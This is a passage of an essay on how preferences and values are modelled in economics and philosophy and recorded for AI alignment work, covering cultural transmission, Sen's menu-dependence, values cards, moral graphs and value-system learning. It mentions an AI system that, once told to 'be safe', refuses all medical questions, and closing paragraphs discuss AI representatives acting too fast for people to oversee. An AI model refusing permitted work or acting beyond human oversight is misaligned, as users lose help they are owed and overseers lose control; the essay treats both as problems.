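In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) try to explain where preferences come from. They assume children are born without any and acquire them from their parents or other adults.

Suppose a share q of the families in a town keep the Sabbath. A Sabbath-keeping parent passes on the practice directly with probability τₐ. If this fails, the child copies an adult picked at random, who keeps the Sabbath with probability q. The child's overall chance of keeping it is therefore τₐ + (1 − τₐ)q. If the other parents pass on their own way of life with probability τ_b, their children keep the Sabbath with probability (1 − τ_b)q. Putting these together, the share changes at the rate

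dq/dt = q(1 − q)(τₐ − τ_b)

If τₐ and τ_b never changed, the group with the higher one would eventually take over the town. But Bisin and Verdier let parents decide how hard to try. Parents care about their children but judge the children's lives by their own preferences, which the two economists call imperfect empathy. Let Dₐ be how much a Sabbath-keeping parent would mind having a child who didn't keep it, and D_b how much the other parents would mind having one who did. If the cost of effort is τ²/2, parents do best to choose

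τₐ = (1 − q)Dₐ and τ_b = qD_b

A Sabbath-keeping parent's effort matters only if the child would otherwise have copied someone from the other group, which has probability 1 − q. Parents in a small minority therefore try hardest, while those in a large majority can mostly rely on the neighbours' influence.

If q is 0.2, Dₐ is 0.6 and D_b is 0.2, then τₐ is 0.48 and τ_b is 0.04, and the share of Sabbath-keepers rises from 20 to about 27 per cent in the next generation. As their share grows, Sabbath-keepers put less effort into passing on their way of life and the others put in more. The share settles at Dₐ/(Dₐ + D_b), or 75 per cent, where both groups make equal effort and both ways of life survive.

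Bisin and Verdier (2001) trace the opposite assumption, perfect empathy, to Stigler and Becker. Parents with perfect empathy judge a child's life by the child's own preferences, and Bisin and Verdier find that a population of such parents does not stay mixed.

Later work has added more traits. Bisin and Verdier (2023), in *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, describe a version with a left, a right and a centre. If people at each extreme mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as the centre, the moderates eventually disappear. Their newest survey, *Economic Models of Identity Formation and Cultural Transmission* (2026), covers people with several identities and includes conditions under which a society converges on narrow identities based on religion, ethnicity or race. Sen feared this outcome in *Identity and Violence*.

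These models drop the assumption that preferences are given before social life. They probably overstate parents' influence, though, since the twin studies found that the shared home accounts for little of the difference in people's values. The models may explain religious membership better than they explain the values in those questionnaires. They also leave out what Dewey called appraisal. In these models, a girl in the town can become a Sabbath-keeper or not, but she can't consider what both sides say and arrive at a view that neither held.

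### A guest and the last apple

In all of these models, each person has a single ranking at any one time and chooses whatever comes highest in it. Sen gives a well-known example of somebody who seems not to choose this way. A guest at dinner would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket and she doesn't want to look greedy, so she takes nothing. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

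Let n be taking nothing, a taking the first apple and b taking the second. Writing C for what she chooses from a set of options, we have

C({n, a}) = {n}

C({n, a, b}) = {a}

This violates a condition called contraction consistency. If someone chooses an option from a set, she should also choose it from any subset that contains it. The guest chooses a from {n, a, b} but not from {n, a}. No single ranking of n, a and b can produce both choices, because choosing n from {n, a} requires n to be above a, and choosing a from {n, a, b} requires a to be above n. She also violates the weak axiom of revealed preference.

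Sen calls this menu-dependence, and it doesn't make the guest irrational. In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen concludes that we can't tell whether a person's choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

People can violate the condition for different reasons. In an older example by Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, a customer orders chicken when a restaurant offers only chicken and steak, but orders steak when it also offers frogs' legs. He may have inferred from the frogs' legs on the menu that the restaurant cooks steak well, whereas the guest already knows what the apple will taste like.

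The usual repair is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple (call it l) is a different act from taking an apple and leaving one (call it a*). The guest ranks a* first, n second and l third, and she follows that ranking with both menus. The small menu is now {n, l}, which is no longer a subset of the large one, so contraction consistency doesn't apply. In Sen's own version of this idea, as Osmani explains it, a "culmination outcome" is just what the person ends up with, such as an apple, while a "comprehensive outcome" includes how she came to have it.

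The repair is reasonable here, but if economists may always redescribe options in this way, no choices can count against the theory. Suppose another guest takes an apple from baskets of two or four and nothing from baskets of one or three. He becomes consistent too if we describe his options as "an apple from an even basket" and "an apple from an odd basket". Hudík says in *When x Becomes xү* that choice theorists have no systematic way to tell when an option stays the same from one menu to another, and have relied on intuition and skill in modelling.

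We accept the first redescription because we know why someone might care about taking the last apple. Knowing this lets the theory make some predictions again. If the guest wants to avoid looking greedy, she should also leave the last pear, and she should take the apple if the host brings in another bowl. But these predictions come from her reason for leaving the apple, not from the two choices.

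Another repair leaves the options unchanged and makes choice conditional on the norm, which is a separate part of the theory. The guest always ranks a above b and b above n. The norm forbids a when the menu is {n, a} and forbids nothing when it is {n, a, b}, and she takes the best option it permits. This describes her well, because she still wants the apple she leaves. But an economist who could invent a new norm for each menu could explain any choice, so the economist needs separate evidence of the norm, such as how the other guests look at someone who breaks it.

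Sen also showed that for any menu and any rule of this kind, there is an "as if" ordering that leads to the same choice without the rule. For the basket with one apple, this ordering ranks taking nothing above taking the apple. So we can't tell from a record of the guest's choice whether she doesn't want the apple or wants it but is obeying a rule.

### Ranking the rankings

Sen's idea of a meta-ranking, a ranking of preference orderings, departs further from the standard model. The first two orderings in this table are Tom's real ordering and his "as if" ordering from the nursery ground, and the third is new.

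| | Profit | Fair dealing | Keeping faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only Tom breaks the agreement | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
| Both keep it | 2nd | 1st | 1st |
| Both break it | 3rd | 3rd | 4th |
| Only Tom keeps it | 4th | 4th | 2nd |

With the new ordering, Tom keeps the agreement whatever Will does. A moral ranking might put keeping faith first, fair dealing second and profit last. Tom's wife might put fair dealing first, because a man who always keeps faith can lose a season's earnings to a cheat.

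Suppose Tom and another fisherman, Jack, both act on the profit ordering. Jack is content, but Tom thinks it is the worst of the three orderings. Their catches are the same, so a ranking inferred from their fishing will be the same too. But Tom is more likely than Jack to ask his wife to hide the key to the boat at night, or to change his ways if someone shows him how. Osmani reports Sen's view that rational people examine the preferences they happen to have, and that acting on a meta-ranking would be more rational than maximizing based on given preferences.

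An economist could write one large utility function covering both Tom's fishing and his request about the key. The function would rank having the key hidden above having it within reach, but it would not include his judgment that one way of ranking outcomes is better than another. A meta-ranking would include that judgment, but it wouldn't explain why the ordering at the top should have authority over Tom, which is what Watson asked about Frankfurt's higher desires.

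### Representing a choice and giving a reason for it

Some utility function can nearly always represent what a person does, since we can usually redescribe the options until her choices fit a ranking. But this does not show that the function describes her reasons. Akerlof and Kranton cite Sen's analogy with light, which behaves as if it were minimizing distance but does not know that it is doing so.

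Three guests might each leave the last apple, one because people are watching, one because she thinks another guest is hungrier, and one because her mother taught her never to take the last of anything. The same utility function can represent all three choices. Peacock makes the same point about sympathy and commitment. He thinks they differ in the reason for the choice, not in how much welfare the person expects from it.

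The economist can reasonably reply that the three guests would behave differently in other circumstances. The first would take the apple if she were alone and the second would take it if everyone had eaten, but the third would still leave it. An economist who includes these circumstances in the options can give each guest her own function. With enough detail, that function might predict everything she does, and I see no limit in principle to how much detail could be added. But the economist first has to know something about the guests' reasons, as with the fishermen's all-things-considered rankings.

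Reasons also have a use besides prediction, because people can assess and dispute them. We can tell the second guest that she is mistaken and nobody else is hungry. We can tell the officer that refusing a duel takes courage, and he can tell us why he disagrees. We can't dispute an α of 0.75 in this way. A ministry forecasting how a tax will affect fish sales can ignore this difference, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whether Margaret should go on deferring to her husband.

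The enriched models answer some of the philosophers' criticisms. Fehr and Schmidt show that economists can give up Edgeworth's first principle and still make precise predictions, so critics can no longer fairly say that the theory needs selfish people. Bisin and Verdier accept the causal claim that society forms preferences and express it in equations.

The models capture only part of the communitarian view. Akerlof and Kranton allow that people often can't choose the categories they belong to. They also take prescriptions as an input, which fits the claim that nobody could want to behave like an officer without a shared idea of what officers do. But they treat the category as something that raises or lowers a person's utility, while Sandel would say that it partly makes up the person whose utility it is. Frankfurt's Luther, who can't recant, raises a different problem. In the officer example,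 a large enough reward for refusing would outweigh any loss of identity. An economist can write a function in which no reward is large enough, but it wouldn't distinguish a man who is glad that he can't recant from one who wishes he could.

Sen's complaint about the single ordering applies to all three models. Each has one ranking per person, which economists use to predict what she will do and often to measure how well off she is. They could keep separate rankings for her choices, welfare and moral judgments, but they would need evidence about her besides what she chose.

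## How values are recorded in data and AI systems

Economists, hospitals and computer programs can use evidence of what someone cares about only if somebody has recorded it, and every way of recording it leaves something out. This has become a practical problem because companies that train AI systems to act in line with people's values need those values in a form that a machine can apply.

The philosophers would each want something different from such a record. For Dewey, it should describe the situation in which the value arose and leave room for changes. Frankfurt would want it to show what a person cannot bring herself to do, and whether she is glad of this. Under Taylor's distinction, it should record how strong a person's desire is separately from how worthy she thinks the desire is. Sandel and MacIntyre would add the attachments, roles and practices that the value belongs to. Sen would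 want to know whether she is pursuing her own goals, acting for somebody else's, or following a rule.

### A daughter decides whether to move home

Beth teaches chemistry in a city. Her father, a widower, has had a stroke and can no longer live alone. She could move back to his village, pay a carer to live with him, or find him a place in a care home near her flat.

As a preference ranking, her view puts moving home first, the carer second and the care home third. The ranking is compact, and a council could combine it with a thousand others to estimate how many care-home places it needs. But it leaves out her reasons. She may want to move home because she thinks she owes it to her father, or because she is sick of teaching.

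When Beth is asked to state her value in a sentence, she says, "Family comes first." That gives a reason anyone can read. But her brother, who lives abroad and won't uproot his small children, could say the same. The sentence doesn't specify which family members come first or what putting them first requires.

A structured record might look like this:

| Heading | Beth's entry |
|---|---|
| Situation | Father can't live alone; brother is abroad |
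| What she looks for in an option | Whether he still decides how his day goes; whether anyone has time to talk to him |
| Worth | Leaving him to strangers would be shabby, even if he got used to it |
| What she cannot do | Put him in the home where her mother died; she doesn't wish she could |
| Roles | Daughter; teacher of a class with exams in June |
| For whose sake | His; she expects to be lonelier and poorer |
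| How she came to think this | Her mother nursed her grandmother; nobody has asked her brother to help |
| What would change her mind | Her father saying he would rather have a carer |

A friend who read this could ask why nobody has asked the brother, a question that neither the ranking nor the sentence would prompt. But the council can't add it up with a thousand others, and it doesn't show whether the exam class matters more to Beth than three months of her father's company. It also depends on somebody's choice of the eight headings, and it gives only Beth's side, in the words she found one afternoon, although some of what she and her father care about may belong to them both.

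### The case against rankings and plain text

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Full-Stack Alignment* for structured records, which they call thick models of value. A thick model defines what counts as a value and records each value's reasons, context and links to other values. The researchers want AI systems and institutions to serve what people value, and think these fail to do so partly because values are recorded poorly. For example, a social network user wants meaningful connection, but the company records this as daily active users and investors see it as quarterly revenue.

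One complaint about preference models is that choices mix values with addiction, social pressure and fads. Economists have tried to clean preferences up, for instance by ignoring choices that people make while addicted, but the preferences don't show which choices to ignore. Interviewers also need some idea of what values are before they can decide what to ask. To find out whether a man values integrity, an interviewer has to know to ask whether he tells awkward truths and keeps inconvenient promises.

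Another complaint is that rankings leave out reasons. One group may rank free speech above the removal of harmful posts because it thinks free speech helps people find the truth, while another ranks them the other way round because it thinks abuse threatens people's safety. The two groups could discuss these reasons, but the rankings alone make them seem to differ only in taste.

The last complaint is about social meaning. Where people greet each other by bowing, custom makes a bow a sign of respect. A modeller who has only preferences to work with must either assume that people get some private reward from bowing or explain it by the benefits it brings them. The constitutive claim applies here too, and it counts against treating the meaning of a bow as a fact about one person's tastes.

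Edelman and colleagues also criticize unstructured text, such as the written principles that developers give to AI systems. Suppose a system is instructed to "be helpful" and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving the answers. The instruction doesn't specify how helpfulness relates to learning or honesty. If the developers later add "be safe", the system may start refusing all medical questions. Edelman and colleagues exempt law from this criticism because courts have precedents and procedures for interpreting legal texts.

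A new teacher given the same instruction to "be helpful" would know what to do about the exam, because she has learned what teachers are for. An AI system trained on a lot of human writing may have learned much of this too. The stronger part of the argument is that nobody can tell from the text alone whether the system has understood how its principles fit together.

The paper groups the ways of restricting what counts as a value or a norm under four headings:

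- *Topic or format.* A record might exclude anything a person wants merely as a means, such as acquiring wealth.
- *Practice.* A rule might count as a norm only if a community accepts it or uses it to cooperate, and a value only if people have relied on it in real moral situations.
- *Fitness.* A value might have to hold up from many standpoints, as honesty does, or a principle might have to be one that nobody could reasonably reject.
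- *Improvement.* A value might have to correct an error in an earlier one, or show how to balance two that conflict. Respect for the person one is talking to, for instance, may explain when to be honest and when to be tactful.

These restrictions can give different results. The code of duelling passes the test of practice, since regiments accepted it and officers used it to justify their actions, but it probably fails the test of fitness, because a widow could reasonably reject it. Anyone who builds a thick model therefore has to make a partly moral decision about which restrictions to use.

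So far there is little evidence by which to judge the proposal. Edelman and colleagues call thick models "still mostly theoretical" and list "few existing implementations" among the models' problems.

### Values cards and the moral graph

Their main example is an earlier trial by three of the same researchers. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) defines values as criteria people use in choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend will check that it is open and quiet enough for an intimate talk. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what she cherishes about the friendship.

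Klingefjord and colleagues credit this definition to Taylor, but he requires more of a value than that it be wanted for its own sake. The woman who chooses the exhilarating holiday wants exhilaration for its own sake, yet Taylor says she is only weighing how much each holiday appeals to her. Klingefjord and colleagues come closer to Taylor's view when they add that a value connects the choice to something the person wants to "uphold, honor, or cherish".

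A values card records a person's value with a title, a short summary and a list of what the person pays attention to when choosing. The list makes vague words such as "honesty" more definite. Three people who value honesty would get different cards if one attends to how strong her evidence is, another to how a listener might misunderstand him, and the third to whether his words feel true to himself.

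The trial involved 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and politics. Each picked one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what to do. In another, a parent asks how to deal with a ten-year-old who won't do his homework. The third is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on January 6th. A chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 language model then interviewed the participant about what the answer should take into account. If someone replied with a slogan such as "Abortion is murder", the chatbot asked about their own choices or people they admired. 97 per cent of participants arrived at a card.

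To combine the cards, the researchers had GPT-4 write short stories in which a person moves from one card's value to another's. Each participant judged whether the people in three such stories had become wiser. If most people judging a story said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the old value to the new one, labelled with the context. They call the resulting network a moral graph, and this one had 85 values and 100 arrows. They chose this method over a plain vote because a vote ignores differences in people's circumstances and gives somebody who has learned from experience the same weight as anyone else.

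The values were ranked with PageRank, a method invented for ranking web pages. It gives a value a high score if arrows lead to it from other high-scoring values. Suppose that ten people think it wiser to protect a sick parent's dignity than just to keep him safe, and four think it wiser still to let him decide which risks to take. Dignity wins a direct vote, ten to four. With PageRank, letting him decide can come first, because it inherits the score of dignity, the value it improves on. This helps if the four have nursed their own parents and know something the others don't, but it does harm if they are mistaken.

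One result suggests that the values of people with relevant experience rise in the ranking. Among participants who said they had had or considered an abortion, the most common card was "Informed Autonomy". As the researchers counted more people's judgments, this card climbed the PageRank ordering but slipped slightly in the count of direct votes. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one value in one scenario.

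The most quoted result is that 89 per cent of participants thought the outcome fair. Each participant saw their own card between two neighbours, one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and said whether their card was in a fair position. They did not judge the whole graph or the behaviour of any AI system.

In another test, participants chose cards that would be wise to apply to their question. They picked cards written for that question 38.2 per cent of the time and cards written for other questions 38.3 per cent of the time. The researchers take this as a sign that the values generalize, but we would also expect it if the cards were vague enough to suit almost any question. The program showed people cards similar to their own, which may partly explain the result.

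The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and Klingefjord and colleagues admit they don't know how much a convincing story could sway people. A skilled writer could describe the officer's growing doubts about duelling as insight or as loss of nerve. A fairer test would show half the participants a story in which the change runs in the opposite direction.

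The 2024 paper left training an AI system on the graph for future work. *Full-Stack Alignment*, which the same three researchers later wrote with many colleagues, still lists as open questions whether the method works for larger and more varied populations, and whether values recorded this way can reliably guide an AI system in ways its users would endorse.

### Standards for a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that an AI system should meet the standards that fit its social role, as we expect of a nurse or a judge, rather than try to match anyone's preferences. It points out that preferences change over time and depend on other people and on social norms, so a person's preferences at one moment are a poor target for a system that will assist her for years.

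They also argue that current training methods are closer to this than developers' descriptions suggest. In the most common method, people compare pairs of answers, a model learns to predict their verdicts, and developers train the system to produce answers that the model scores highly. The people comparing answers are usually judging which one is more helpful, truthful or harmless, regardless of which they would want for themselves. Developers often call these verdicts preferences, but they are evidence about a standard, much as a wine judge's scores are evidence about a wine's quality and not only about her own taste.

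If Beth asks an AI assistant for help, a system that matches preferences will use her ranking to search for houses near her father's village. A good assistant, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe it, would not assume it already knew what she wanted. It would recognize that some choices are hard and help her understand her options without pretending to know which was best. It would put her values ahead of a passing request where the two conflicted, and let those values develop without steering them. It would also respect other people, including her father.

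This resembles MacIntyre's view that people learn what to aim at from the standards of a practice. But people have argued for centuries about what makes a good doctor, while the role of AI assistant is only a few years old. The paper therefore proposes that everybody with a stake in a system should negotiate its standards. Marilyn Friedman's question about communities applies here too, since some people have much less say than others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest, for example, that developers judging what is harmful might give more weight to the people most exposed to the harm, because a majority may not notice an insult aimed at somebody else.

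The assistant's role doesn't settle what to do about Margaret, the wife whose parents raised her to defer. An assistant that respects her values will help her serve her husband, but trying to change those values may be manipulative. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize the general difficulty, saying that preferences changed by oppressive surroundings are no better informed than the old ones, and that it isn't obvious how to tell legitimate changes from illegitimate ones.

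### Learning a society's values from its choices

Interviews are slow, so some researchers try to use computers to infer values from people's choices. In *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025) assume that the members of a society largely agree about what each value means but differ in how much it matters to them. Their program learns one shared scale for each value, which measures how well an option serves it. It also sorts people into groups and gives each group its own set of weights, which represent how much each value matters to that group.

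They tested the program on a Swiss survey in which 388 rail travellers each chose between two routes nine times. The routes differed in travel time, price, number of changes and the interval between trains. The researchers assumed that three values guided the choices. With three groups, averaged over ten runs, the program found:

| Travellers in group | Weight on time | Weight on cost | Weight on comfort | Choices the weights match |
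|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

The weights matched 84.5 per cent of the average traveller's choices, compared with 80.7 per cent when everyone shared one set. The groups also seem to reflect real differences between travellers. Business travellers made up 23 per cent of the group that cared most about time but only 9 per cent of the whole sample, even though the program had no information about why people were travelling.

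The program's scales matched the meanings of the three values perfectly, but the researchers supplied those meanings, so the match is not evidence that the travellers agreed about them. A quicker route counted as better for time, a cheaper one as better for cost, and one with both fewer changes and more frequent trains as better for comfort. In the 28 per cent of cases where a route was better on only one of the two comfort measures, the program could give comfort any score. The researchers suspect that this is why comfort received nearly all the weight when all the travellers shared one set of weights. If the same thing happened in the largest of the three groups, the comfort scores there partly reflect whatever fitted the travellers' choices.

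The researchers also trained an ordinary model that scored each route without representing values. This single model for all travellers matched about 96 per cent of their choices. A flexible model may fit quirks that wouldn't recur, but the researchers conclude that the travellers' choices were too complicated to capture with a few weights on simple values. Their value-based method makes the choices easier to explain but is less accurate.

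*Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues, 2026) extends the method from single choices to sequences of actions and tests it in simulated environments. The program also learns a way of acting that suits each group. The paper describes the framework as "welfarist utilitarian" because it treats each value as a source of good and adds them up. Enough of one value can therefore make up for a lack of another, so the framework does not easily represent Beth's inability to put her father in the home where her mother died.

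### Agreeing about meanings

The 2026 paper assumes a "near-consensus" on what values mean and gives medicine as an example. This sounds close to Taylor's claim that people judge what is worthy in a shared language, but his claim is about what makes a verdict possible in the first place. The programs measure agreement by comparing individuals' verdicts. Matching verdicts may be evidence that people share such a language, but verdicts can also match without any shared understanding.

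People who share a language can also disagree about what its words apply to. The officer and his colonel both prize courage, but they disagree about whether it takes courage to refuse a duel. A program that assumes one meaning of courage has to treat at least one man's judgments as errors. Even doctors argue about what counts as benefiting a patient.

The assumption is reasonable for trains, since everyone agrees that two hours is quicker than three. But by Klingefjord and colleagues' definition, saving time and money would not usually count as values, because most people want to save them for the sake of something else. The method works best where people disagree least. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues accept that people in multicultural societies may not agree on what values mean, and suggest that later versions of the method could let these meanings vary from person to person.

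### Who writes the grammar

Edelman and colleagues compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people form sentences without telling them what to say. But a grammar for values can change what people can say. On the question about abortion, Klingefjord and colleagues contrast the rule "Follow the word of the religious leader" with a criterion from their interviews, helping the girl find people in her life with more wisdom and experience. A devout participant might reply that she meant the girl should obey God, which is different from gaining perspective.

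The trial offers some evidence against this worry. People who began with slogans were as likely as the others to say that the process had captured what they cared about. However, a chatbot had drafted their cards, and people often accept a flattering description of themselves. Edelman and colleagues criticize plain text for a similar reason, since after a long conversation it is hard to tell what a user would have said unprompted from what she merely accepted. The cards are also text, so the format doesn't remove the problem.

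A list of things to attend to also records some values better than others. It works well for Beth's wish that her father go on deciding how his day goes. It works less well for a promise, because someone may keep her word without considering the merits of the options. It has no entry for what a person cannot bring herself to do. The card's designers didn't intend to exclude Sen's rules or Frankfurt's necessities, but the cards alone would show little of either.

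### Whether people act on the values they state

People may describe their values sincerely and then act differently. *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems* (Liscio, Siebert and colleagues, 2024) examines conflicts between choices and stated reasons in a survey about energy policy in Súdwest-Fryslân, a Dutch municipality. The survey's 1,376 participants each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 explained at least one choice. For example, a participant might support a subsidy that experts associate with sustainability but write only about saving money.

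The researchers compared several ways of estimating which values mattered most to each person. Some methods gave priority to people's written reasons when these conflicted with their choices, following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's view that people who value something treat it as a reason when they deliberate. Dealing with the conflicts brought the estimates closer to those of human readers. The researchers also tried getting the correct reading of the written reasons for the participants whose choices and reasons differed most, but this worked no better than existing ways of deciding whom to ask.

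This supports recording people's reasons as well as their choices, but it doesn't show that stated values predict conduct. The choices were points in a survey, so nobody had to give anything up, and people reading the same answers judged success. A better test would be to interview people like Beth before they had to decide and find out a year later what they had done.

Even then, a mismatch between recorded values and behavior would not always mean that the record was wrong. Frankfurt's unwilling addict takes the drug but also tries to stop, so a record that he wants to be free of it is accurate. If people's stated values had no effect on what they did, regretted or tried to change, the record would show only how they like to describe themselves.

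### When the person changes

Suppose Beth's father tells her in March that he would rather have a carer. If her assistant still uses a record she made in January, it may keep showing her houses in his village. A date on each entry would help, and so would the heading for what would change her mind. Neither would help with a change she didn't foresee, and Dewey thought deliberation often produces such changes.

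The moral graph can change somewhat, because people can add values and arrows. But the arrows record what most participants thought wiser at the time, so a person who moves against them appears to have become less wise, even if she has noticed something the others missed. Requiring each new value to improve on an old one carries the same risk, since somebody has to judge what counts as an improvement.

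A record may also change the person it describes. Edelman and colleagues warn of "value collapse", in which people drift from what they cared about towards thinner aims that are easier to measure. They have targets such as engagement figures in mind, but if an assistant keeps reminding Beth of the two things she said she looks for in an option, she may gradually stop looking for anything else. A richer record makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

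Recording people's values is most dangerous when the record is used instead of asking them. Edelman and colleagues suggest that AI representatives could one day use citizens' recorded values to negotiate on their behalf, for instance over a building project, without polling them first. They think this may be necessary because companies' AI systems could act faster than voters or regulators can respond. Not polling people would weaken Dewey's case for democracy, since they can't report what others have missed if nobody asks them. The paper leaves open how such representatives could stay legitimate while acting too fast for people to oversee them.
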